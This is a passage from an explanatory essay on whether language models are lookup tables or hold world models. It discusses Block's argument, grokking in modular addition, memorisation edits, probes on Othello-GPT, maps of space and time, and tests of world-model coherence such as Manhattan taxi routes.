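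*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, disputes that his example shows we need to look inside. It argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour is what shows that it lacks intelligence. This is a good reply about any table that someone could actually build, because a persistent questioner would find gaps in it, but Block stipulates that his table has no gaps for the length of the test. He considers the objection that the machine could not discuss this week's news, and answers that an intelligent castaway couldn't either.

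### The size of the table

Block also considers the objection that his machine is impossible. He cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word English sentences, and assumes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that a definition of intelligence has to hold in every logically possible case, even those that physics forbids.

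That is a reasonable defence of his argument, but it doesn't help anyone who thinks that actual language models are tables of this kind. An actual model has to fit in a computer. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and we want a table with an entry for every possible context of just ten tokens. The number of entries is

50,000¹⁰ = (5 × 10⁴)¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷

A model with ten trillion (10¹³) weights has one weight for every 10³⁴ entries. Most of these contexts are gibberish that nobody would need to store, but even Miller's grammatical sentences outnumber the weights by a factor of 10¹⁷.

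A defender of the deflationary view can reply that the table needs to store only the contexts that occur in the training text. A text of twenty trillion tokens contains at most twenty trillion different ten-token contexts, and a table of that size would fit on a large set of disks. However, like LOOK-UP, the table of falling times, it gives no output for an input that isn't listed, and people write new sequences of ten tokens all the time.

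Designers of n-gram models deal with this by letting the program back off to a shorter context. If the last ten tokens are not in the table, the program tries the last nine, then the last eight, until it finds a match. It then always has an answer, but it ignores everything before the part that matched. Consider this passage:

"Marta put the spare key in the teapot. An hour later her brother asked where it was, and she told him to look in the"

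The next word should be "teapot". A table of ten-token contexts can't use the first sentence, and might predict "mirror", because people often tell one another to look in the mirror. A table of twenty-token contexts is just long enough to include "teapot". But there are about 10⁹⁴ possible contexts of that length, and this one is almost certainly not in the table, so the program falls back on a shorter context that leaves the word out. Language models handle such passages easily, which requires some procedure that works on passages they have never seen, such as finding where the key went and copying the word. Lin therefore describes the product of training as an approximation to how language continues in context, not "a table of canned completions".

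The arithmetic rules out a pure table but not a table with some tricks added. Block suggests that a hybrid of a fairly small set of stored conversations and a "bag of tricks" like those of the Eliza chatbot might converse as well as most people. This is the most plausible form of the deflationary view today. We have to assess it by finding out what networks do with inputs they haven't seen, not by counting possible sentences.

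### From table to rule in a small network

The clearest case comes from a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the kind of network used in language models. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add numbers modulo 113. This is addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 past a full turn, so the answer is 13.

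There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The input represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in it indicated that 56 comes after 55. The network had more than 200,000 weights, ample room to store the training answers one by one.

At first it did just that. It soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on new ones. Then, after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training questions), its accuracy on the new questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one researcher discovered it when he went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run.

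Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network gets its answers. If 113 points are evenly spaced around a circle, the number n is at an angle of n × 360/113 degrees, so 55 is at 175.2° and 71 is at 226.2°. Turning through both angles gives 401.4°, which is one full turn plus 41.4°, the angle for 13. Wrapping round needs no separate step because a full turn leads back to the same point.

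The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines the angles x and y of the two numbers with the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching identity for sin(x + y). For each possible answer c, it then turns back by the angle of c and takes the cosine of the angle that remains. When c is 13, no angle remains and the cosine is 1, the highest possible value.

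With this one circle, 13 would score only slightly higher than its neighbours. The number 12 is only 3.2° away, so it would score 0.998, the cosine of 3.2°. The network widens the gap by using five circles at once, on which the step from one number to the next is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. If we weight the circles equally, the right answer scores 1 on each, or 5 in total, while 12 scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, or about −2 in total. No wrong answer can score 5, because 113 is prime and no other number lands exactly on the right point.

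Interventions give strong evidence that the network works this way. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five circles from the output, the errors grew sharply. Removing everything except the five circles lowered the penalty by 70%, so the rest had been slightly hurting the network's performance. When they removed the ten quantities, a sine and a cosine for each circle, from the activity of the network's hidden layer, the average penalty rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 (−log 1/113) that the network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

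### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the rule, they went back through the training run to see when it had appeared. At each stage, they deleted the five circles from the network's output and checked how well the network still did on the training questions. They found that training had three phases.

During the memorisation phase, the first 1,400 epochs, the network kept improving on the training questions even when tested without the circles. Its answers came from something like a table. The next phase, which lasted until about epoch 9,400, is called circuit formation, a circuit being a part of a network that carries out a particular computation. In this phase the network kept getting worse without the circles, although its ordinary score on the training questions stayed perfect. It was increasingly using the rule even for questions whose answers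 it had stored. During the cleanup phase, which lasted until about epoch 14,000, the memorised answers faded and accuracy on new questions rose sharply.

So the rule took shape well before the test score improved. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised answers, which interfered with the rule. For thousands of epochs, anyone who looked only at the test score would have thought the network was still just a table.

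Weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, drove the change. A weight stays large only if the training data keep pushing it back up. Storing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights overall than storing one rule that produces them all, so weight decay favours the rule. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes the process as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. With less weight decay, Nanda and colleagues' networks took much longer to generalise, and without it or some similar pressure they never did. When the networks had enough training questions, the delay disappeared and they improved on old and new questions together.

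In Block's machine, a programmer had thought of every reply. Here the researchers supplied the answers to 3,830 questions, but not the circles or the trigonometry, and the network could answer thousands of other questions.

### How far the result extends to large models

The experiment shows that a network trained only to predict answers can learn to calculate them instead of storing them. It is much weaker evidence about how often large language models do this.

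Language has few exact rules like the one for addition modulo 113, and a language model typically sees most of its training text only once or a few times, whereas this network trained on the same few thousand questions for 40,000 epochs. Nanda and colleagues note that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks, and that analysing even this network took them a great deal of manual work.

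Different networks can also learn different methods for the same task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes earlier work in which some networks learned a method nicknamed "pizza" instead of the "clock" method above, and some used several methods at once. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that grokking becomes less pronounced as the number of terms in the sum grows from two to five, and that it is still hard to explain fully how large language models do modular addition. Rotation is unusually well suited to arithmetic that wraps round, but for ordinary addition, researchers have found that language models rely on many narrow heuristics.

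### Recitation in large models

Large models memorise some of their training text. The usual test is to give a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues the passage word for word. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) note in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* that a surprisingly large share of ordinary chatbot conversations contain substantial recitation. They asked whether a model recites with the same weights that it uses for everything else.

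Their method uses the curvature of the loss (the training penalty), which is roughly how sharply the penalty rises when the weights are nudged in a given direction. The average penalty over a large sample of text rises sharply if the direction matters to a mechanism the model uses on many texts, but hardly changes if it matters only to one memorised passage, even though the penalty on that passage rises a lot. Merullo and colleagues estimated the curvature from about 20 million tokens, broke the weights into components, and deleted those with the lowest average curvature.

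They did this in three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with about seven billion weights. For the main test, they collected passages that the model could recite and gave it 64 tokens of each. Before the edit, the model produced the next 48 tokens exactly in 99.9% of cases, and afterwards in 3.4%. Because they chose passages the model had memorised, the 99.9% doesn't measure how much of its training text it has memorised overall. The edit also cut exact recall of famous historical quotations from 99.9% to 16.1%, although they hadn't used any quotations to develop the edit.

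Other abilities suffered much less, but to different degrees:

| Kind of task | Example | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | Working out whether "False or not (True) and False" is true | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source supplied | Answering a trivia question with the relevant Wikipedia page | 93–99% |
| Questions from memory | Answering a trivia question without the page | 74–86% |
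| Mathematics | Adding two-digit numbers | 66–74% |
| Recitation | Continuing a memorised passage | 3–16% |

An edit that destroyed most of the model's ability to recite memorized text left its logical reasoning almost unaffected, and slightly improved it on some tests. If the model only stored sequences, the edit should have ruined its logical reasoning too. This is good evidence that recitation and logical reasoning depend largely on different components. The separation isn't complete, and the edited model was somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

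Arithmetic is harder to interpret. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. The edit may have deleted sums that the model had memorised. But Merullo and colleagues point out that the deleted components could also have been a precise calculation mechanism that the model uses for few other texts. Low average curvature indicates that a component has a narrow use, which could be true of either a memorised sum or a calculation mechanism.

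Facts are an intermediate case. The edit hardly affected the most common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%. A model that has memorised that Paris is the capital of France can use that fact in sentences it has never seen, whereas an n-gram table has entries only for particular words in a particular order. People who understand geography have also memorised a lot of capitals, so memorising facts does not in itself show a lack of understanding.

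Models also seem to use n-gram statistics. Beckmann and Queloz cite work from 2024 and 2025 on models that detect n-grams and learn their frequencies, and argue that such mechanisms exist alongside more sophisticated ones in the same model. Even if an n-gram table matched a large share of a model's predictions, that figure would be hard to interpret, because much of any text is easy to predict from the last few words, and a person's predictions would match the table's there too. Cases like Marta's teapot separate a model from a table, and they could matter most even if they were a small share of the total.

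### Learning a rule from statistics

We can't tell what a language model has learned just from the fact that it learned from statistics. Kepler found his third law in a table of the planets' distances and periods, but the law is a general rule relating the two. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues' network learned everything it had from regularities in 3,830 examples. After 1,400 epochs it had little more than a list of answers, and after 14,000 it had a rule, yet "It is only statistics" was equally true of it at both points. Beckmann and Queloz therefore think we should ask which mechanisms a particular model uses for a particular task, instead of looking for one verdict on language models as a class.

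A critic like Bender can accept all of this and still object that manipulating symbols by a rule is not the same as understanding what they mean. The network's 113 symbols stood for numbers only because the researchers read them that way. If the researchers had used the same symbols for positions on a dial, or for days in a 113-day cycle, the training data and the circles would have been the same.

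## What have researchers found inside models that tracks the world?

People write about things such as cities, bridges and drinks, so a model that predicts text well might come to track those things. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who calls text a projection of the world and thinks a network trained on it learns a compressed, usable representation of what the text is about.

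If models do represent the world, they could do so in more or less powerful ways. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas compares world models to maps, orreries and simulators. A map is a static picture of how things are arranged. An orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, can show where the planets will be next year, but its gears allow only the motions that its maker built in. A simulator calculates what happens from the current state and the laws that govern it, so its user can change something and see what follows. For example, a simulator based on Newton's laws could work out the Earth's new orbit if the Sun had twice its mass, which an orrery can't do.

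### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen fact from a model's activations. Suppose they want to know whether a model represents which cities are in Europe. They run the model on thousands of city names. For each name they record the activations at some layer, which form a list of numbers x, together with the right answer. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, has one weight for each number in the list. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant b:

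score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A positive score means "in Europe" and a negative score means "elsewhere". Training adjusts w and b until the scores fit the right answers as well as possible. The researchers then test the probe on cities it wasn't trained on.

A real model has thousands of activations at each layer, but three are enough for an example. If x = (3, 1, 2), w = (1, −2, 0) and b = −2, the score is 3 − 2 + 0 − 2 = −1, so the probe classifies this city as outside Europe. The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far x lies along it. When a linear probe works well, researchers say that the model represents the fact linearly, or as a direction. For a fact with several possible values, they train a set of weights for each value and choose the value with the highest score. For a quantity such as a year, they use the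 score itself as the estimate.

Chen and colleagues note that researchers often take decoding techniques like this one to reveal world models. But an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. A complicated probe could also compute the fact by itself, as with the robot's floor plan, so researchers keep probes simple. They also train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights for comparison.

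### Interventions

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output. With a linear probe, they can add some multiple α of the probe's weights to the activations:

x′ = x + αw

This raises the score by α times the sum of the squared weights. In the example above, that sum is 5, so with α = 1 the activations become (4, −1, 2) and the score rises from −1 to 4. The probe now puts the city in Europe by arithmetic alone, so the test is how the model continues from the altered activations. If the model uses this direction to represent being in Europe, it should now name a European country when someone asks where the city is.

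If researchers alter the direction and the answer doesn't change, that suggests the model doesn't use the direction, while gibberish suggests they have damaged the model. In the best interventions, researchers therefore predict a specific new output, preferably one the model would hardly ever produce by accident.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known study to combine the two methods is *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which used the board game Othello. Kenneth Li, who led the study, wanted a setting in which researchers would know exactly what "the world" was. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which start out filled. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc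 can change colour several times in a game, so you can't read the current colours directly from a list of the squares played.

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small eight-layer transformer, on 20 million such lists from games of random legal moves. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board. Its vocabulary was 60 arbitrary tokens, one for each square a player can fill, and nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4. It was trained to predict the next move, so it was learning to play legally, not to win.

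After training, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorised the games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes did better, but they were still wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small two-layer networks, were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so its success depended on something that Othello-GPT had learned.

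To intervene, Li and colleagues chose a square in a game position and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe classified it as, say, black instead of white. They repeated this at each layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers also receive information that an earlier edit doesn't change. Changing one disc changes which moves are legal. If N moves were legal on the altered board, they took the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

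Over 1,000 positions, the edited network made an average of 0.12 such errors, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions when judged against the altered boards. Li and colleagues repeated the test on another 1,000 boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, and the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. This second result is the most impressive in the paper because no game in the training data could have led to these boards, so the network could not have learned from examples which moves are legal on them.

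### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because they classified squares as black, white or empty. Othello-GPT instead represents occupied squares as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. With the categories mine, yours and empty, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy on the same network.

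Representing discs as mine and yours makes sense because the rules are the same for both players, so the network can use one procedure for finding legal moves, whoever is about to play. It also explains why a linear probe can't recover the colours, though a nonlinear probe easily can. Let s be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when s and t are equal, so a linear score would have to be positive for (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and negative for (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). But any score of the form w₁s + w₂t + b adds up to 2b over each pair, so it can't be positive for both members of one pair and negative for both members of the other.

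Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against projecting our preconceptions onto a model. A failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks a representation, because the researchers may have chosen categories that seem natural to them but that the model does not use.

The new probes also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer, instead of making many small adjustments. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the original method. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc from the board and reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

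They could also follow parts of the computation. Some components of the network take in information only from the current player's moves, and others only from the opponent's. A square stays occupied once someone has played on it, so the list of past moves is enough to find the empty squares. A probe can identify them with 98.9% accuracy partway through the first layer. The network also has directions that represent which discs the latest move flipped. In the second half of a game, however, it often computes the legal moves before the probes can read the whole board correctly, which suggests that it relies partly on shortcuts at that stage.

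Othello-GPT fits the definition of a world model from the robot example quite well. A simple function, the linear probe, can recover the board from the activations, and the network's moves depend on the information the probe recovers. The definition also requires that no equally simple function can recover the board from the input. Li and colleagues point out that a linear function of the move list can identify which squares are occupied, so only the discs' colours meet this requirement.

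In Andreas's terms, the network's representation of the board is by itself a map, which Othello-GPT updates after each move. Turning an orrery's handle can't move a planet off its track, but Li and colleagues edited the representation into a board state that no game could reach, and the network still gave the moves that the rules allow. This is a simulator's ability on a very small scale, partly because the test stopped after one move and partly because it changed only the position and not the rules.

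### Other models and the limits of a board game

Othello-GPT is a single small network, so it could have been unusual. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven models on the game, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about seven billion parameters. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven had error rates below 0.1% in predicting the next move. The error rates rose to between 3% and 6% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Models pretrained on text often did worse at Othello than copies trained only on the game.

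Yuan and Søgaard worried that probes can pick up accidental correlations, so they compared the models with each other instead. They looked for a linear transformation to line up one model's activations with another's during the same game. After alignment, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from about 70% to 97%, where 100% means the activations point in exactly the same directions.

This is weaker evidence than Yuan and Søgaard suggest. Two networks trained on the same games could share a structure that has little to do with the board. They also compared models that had seen only 20,000 games. After that much training on random games, the models still made illegal predictions between 27% and 38% of the time, so what they had in common was not yet a reliable grasp of the rules. The low error rates after full training show that many kinds of model can learn the game, but the edits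 to Othello-GPT remain the best evidence about how one of them plays it.

A bigger problem is that Othello is much simpler than the world that people write about. The board has 64 squares with three possible states each, and the position and whose turn it is determine which moves are legal. Every game in the training data follows the rules, whereas text contains mistakes, lies and fiction. In *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas gives an old example of what a reader needs to know to predict text. Janet and Penny are buying a present for Jack. Janet suggests a top, and Penny objects that he already has one and begins to say what he will do. To finish her sentence sensibly, one has to keep track of what Jack owns, as Othello-GPT keeps track of the discs, but also know how people react to a present they already have, which has no counterpart in a list of Othello moves. Othello-GPT shows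 that training on sequences can produce a world model, but researchers have to study models trained on ordinary text to find out whether it has done so in a language model.

### Maps of place and time

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through the models, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from these activations. They did the same for dates, using dead historical figures, songs, films, books and newspaper headlines.

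The table shows the probes' accuracy on names left out of their training. An R² of 1 means every prediction was exact, and an R² of 0 means the probe did no better than predicting the average value for every name.

| Names | What the probe predicted | R², 7-billion-parameter model | R², 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places around the world | Latitude and longitude | 0.88 | 0.91 |
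| Places in the United States | Latitude and longitude | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | Latitude and longitude | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | Year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | Release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Newspaper headlines | Publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Nonlinear probes did hardly any better. The model represented the locations of places around the world well but those within New York poorly, perhaps because people write much less about a particular school or bridge in Brooklyn than about Los Angeles.

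However, as Gurnee and Tegmark point out, the probe might have learned the map itself rather than extracted it from the model. Suppose the model represented only which country each place is in. A probe could learn from its training data where each country is, and place every French town in the middle of France. The probe would get a high score even though the model had no information about distances or directions.

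Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out whole countries when they trained the probes. The error for a place was the share of other places that the probe put closer to the place's true position than it put the place itself, so chance would give 50%. For the largest model, the average error was 7% when the probe had trained on other places in the same country, and 16% when it had not. The probes tended to put a missing country in roughly the right direction from the others, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map in the model, since a hierarchy of categories such as continents and regions might produce the same result. The evidence is better for dates, where leaving out an entire century of historical figures raised the error only from 11.5% to 11.9%. It is worse for New York, where leaving out a borough raised the error from 26% to 43%,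 not far from chance.

They also found individual neurons in the models that track place or date. When they gave a model the title and creator of a work followed by "was written in 19", changing the value of one date-tracking neuron was enough to change the decade the model predicted. So the model uses at least some of this information.

A model can learn a map from text because text contains a lot of geographic information. Earlier researchers had recovered rough positions for a few hundred well-known cities just from how often their names occur together. Llama 2 has learned only a map in Andreas's sense, which can give Lisbon's location but can't predict what an earthquake there would do. Gurnee and Tegmark say the map isn't a dynamic causal model of the world, though they expect that a fuller world model would need something like it.

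### A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge

A probe can find only the concepts researchers choose to look for. In 2024, a team at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, which doesn't need concepts chosen in advance. It is a second network that learns thousands or millions of directions from a model's activations alone, and rewrites the activations as sums of a few of these directions. Researchers call the directions features, and work out what each one stands for by checking which inputs make it active.

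One feature the team found in Claude 3 Sonnet was active whenever the Golden Gate Bridge came up. Beckmann and Queloz describe two checks on whether it represents the bridge. The feature was sensitive to the bridge, responding to phrases like "the colored bridge in SF", descriptions in other languages, and even photographs. It also had to be specific to the bridge, because a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general would have responded to the same inputs. Other bridges and San Francisco landmarks activated it only weakly.

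The team then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, and the altered model brought every conversation round to the bridge. When asked about its physical form, the original model replied that it was an AI and had none, while the altered model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its towers and cables.

This shows that the feature affects what the model writes in a way that fits its interpretation. But no ordinary text would push the feature to ten times its maximum, so the experiment is less informative about how the model normally uses it. A feature is also just one element of a possible world model, and this one alone doesn't show how the bridge is related to anything else. The same team found millions of other features, including one for transport infrastructure that responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. To find a world model among them, researchers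 would have to show how the features are connected.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model from Anthropic. Their method identifies which features activated which others as the model produced its answer to a single prompt. It then removes all but the most influential features, leaving a diagram small enough for a person to read.

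One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". According to the diagram, it reached this answer in two steps, rather than by recalling a sentence that contained Dallas, capital and Austin. First, the word "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. These then combined with features that promote the name of a capital to produce "Austin".

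Lindsey and colleagues tested the diagram by replacing the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The question still mentioned Dallas, so the model must have been using the state to find the capital rather than recalling a stored answer to the whole question. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news article on the research, describes a similar swap. With the prompt "the opposite of small is", the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, and the model wrote "little" instead of "large".

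Later work has found the same pattern beyond that one city. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a version of the method that is automated with help from another language model. The researchers applied it to 100 questions of this form, half about American states and half about countries, and it found the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. Switching off the features for that intermediate step made the right answer less probable, and doubling their strength made it more probable. The same was true of questions that the model had originally got wrong.

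*MicroLens* (2026), from November, repeats the swap from Texas to California in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and gets the same answer, Sacramento. On 25 questions about American cities that the model answered correctly, the state became readable from its activations before the capital did in 92% of cases. The model answered only 30 of 51 questions about cities in other countries correctly. Most of its errors, on both American and foreign cities, gave the state or country instead of the capital, such as "Florida" for Tampa and "Switzerland" for Zurich. In these cases the model seems to have made the first connection but not the second, as one would expect if they are separate steps.

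These experiments add connections to the map, giving it more structure than a set of coordinates. The model can go from a city to its state and from the state to its capital, much as a person can follow two roads on a map without having travelled that route before. When Texas is swapped for California, the model only has to look up the capital of a different state. It doesn't have to work out what would happen if Dallas were in California, so this is still a map.

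### Possible and impossible events

A simulator of the everyday world would have to distinguish what can happen from what can't. In *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025, presented at ICLR in April 2026), Lepori, Hu and colleagues looked for this distinction in open models from four families, with up to 13 billion parameters. They used sentences describing probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, and with fire impossible. Chilling a drink with yesterday is inconceivable, because the sentence makes no sense.

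Their method is even simpler than an ordinary linear probe. They took pairs of sentences that differed only in category, recorded the activations at the final full stop of each, and subtracted one from the other. The average of these differences gives a direction v:

v = average of (activations for the probable sentence − activations for the impossible one)

To classify a new pair, the researchers calculated v·x for each sentence and labelled the sentence with the higher value as probable. They found a separate direction in the same way for each pair of categories.

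Lepori and colleagues tested whether such directions just measure how often people write sentences like these. They used sentences that were about equally frequent across all four categories, and compared the directions with the probability that the model gave to each sentence as a whole. They also tested the directions on pairs of sentences from other studies. Some pairs contained the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In others, the nonsensical sentence contained the more closely related word, as when a microscope, rather than a traveller, funds scientific research. For pairs of this last type, the nonsensical sentence systematically had the higher probability, but the directions reliably distinguished the two sentences.

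In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions did at least as well as sentence probability for every pair of categories in these tests. Results for smaller models were mixed. Neuroscience News' *How AI “Brain States” Decode Reality*, which reproduces a Brown University press release, reports roughly 85% accuracy even in distinguishing improbable events from impossible ones, which are among the hardest to tell apart. This distinction was also the last to appear during training, and young children find it difficult too.

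People themselves don't always agree about what is possible. Lepori and colleagues used three of the directions to predict what share of people would call an event possible, and fitted a simple statistical model to people's answers to other sentences. These are some of the examples they give for Gemma 2 9B:

| "Someone is about to…" | People who said it was possible | Prediction from the directions | Prediction from sentence probability |
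|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The directions follow people's uncertainty fairly well, including the near-even split over five days without sleep, though 25% is much too high for five years. Some agreement was expected because the statistical model learned from people's answers, but it did worse when trained the same way with sentence probabilities or random directions.

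It is less clear what the directions represent. The one that separates improbable from impossible events also correlates with how grammatical a sentence is and how easy it is to imagine, so it may not measure only possibility. The evidence that models use the directions is also weak. Lepori and colleagues added them to two small models as the models completed sentences. When steered towards impossible events, Gemma 2 2B wrote about feeding a child with "a new song" and measuring furniture with a telescope. But Llama 3.2 3B still wrote about hitting a ball with a bat, even when steered towards inconceivable events. The completions became more surprising on average, but the researchers compared them only with text from the unaltered models, and adding an unrelated direction might also have made the text stranger.

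If the directions do represent what is possible, they contain information that a map leaves out. They still do less than an orrery or a simulator, because sorting events into possible and impossible doesn't require working out how they would unfold. Someone can know that a fire won't chill a drink without knowing how hot the drink will get. Lepori and colleagues suggest using the same method on sentences that break different physical laws, which would show which of those laws a model has learned from text.

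## How accurate and coherent are the world models inside these systems?

A language model's internal world model can be accurate enough for most tasks and still contain many errors. The probes and edits that researchers used on Othello-GPT can show that a world model exists, but they check it one fact at a time, so they can miss errors in how the facts fit together. Several teams have looked for such errors, mostly in small artificial worlds where they know every right answer.

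### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers from scratch only to give directions in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example consisted of a start, a destination and a series of compass directions, such as "north, north, east". The models were not given the map itself. One was trained on the shortest routes, another on routes that would be shortest in varying traffic, and a third on random walks through the streets. The largest model had 1.5 billion weights.

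All three models scored highly on the usual tests. For pairs of starts and destinations that they had not seen in training, their top prediction for the next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one in 97% of cases. A linear probe could identify the current intersection from each model's activations more than 90% of the time.

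Predicting legal next moves is weaker evidence of an accurate world model than it seems. Vafa and colleagues show this with a variant of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the game, can only pick an illegal move after a column has filled up. If each column holds 1,000 discs, its pick is legal in more than 99% of positions.

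The difference between two positions may matter only many moves later, so Vafa and colleagues also compared longer continuations. Two routes to the same destination that have reached the same corner can continue in exactly the same ways. If they have reached different corners, some series of turns is possible from one but not the other. The table shows how well the models' predictions matched these two facts. It also shows what happened when the researchers sometimes forced a detour by replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one.

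| Trained on | Same corner treated alike | Differences between corners recognised | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 10% | Detours at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Routes in varying traffic | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

When one turn in a hundred was a detour, roughly a third of the model's routes failed. The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 tokens, so at that rate roughly a third of such routes would contain at least one detour. A single forced turn was therefore usually enough to ruin a route, whereas a driver with even a rough map of Manhattan could recover from one wrong turn.

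Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's directions implied. Their program used real streets where possible and added a new one only when a route made no sense without it. The resulting maps contained streets that supposedly ran north-west but pointed east, and streets that passed over others. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's. The map they drew from those routes was much closer to the real one.

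The best-known of these maps comes from the model trained on random walks, which handled detours far better than the other two. It also told different corners apart almost perfectly, but it often failed to treat two routes to the same corner alike. That test is strict, because a single continuation that the model allows after one route but not the other counts as a failure. This model seems to have learned something that works like a street map nearly everywhere, with enough local errors that the map looks strange when they are all drawn together. The model trained on shortest routes is a much better example of good performance without a usable map.

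### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast between two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games, whose internal board representation researchers have read and edited, did well on both kinds of comparison and kept playing almost perfectly after forced moves. The version trained on championship games did badly on both, and its play broke down as soon as the researchers forced a move. Li and colleagues had already found that the championship version's top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the random-game version.

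Beckmann and Queloz point out that the championship version's move predictions depend on discs all over the board, while the other version's depend only on the discs that make the move legal. They take the wider pattern as a sign that the model grasps the board as a system. But the championship version is the one that fails the coherence tests, so the extra discs may help it guess what an expert would play without improving its grasp of the rules.

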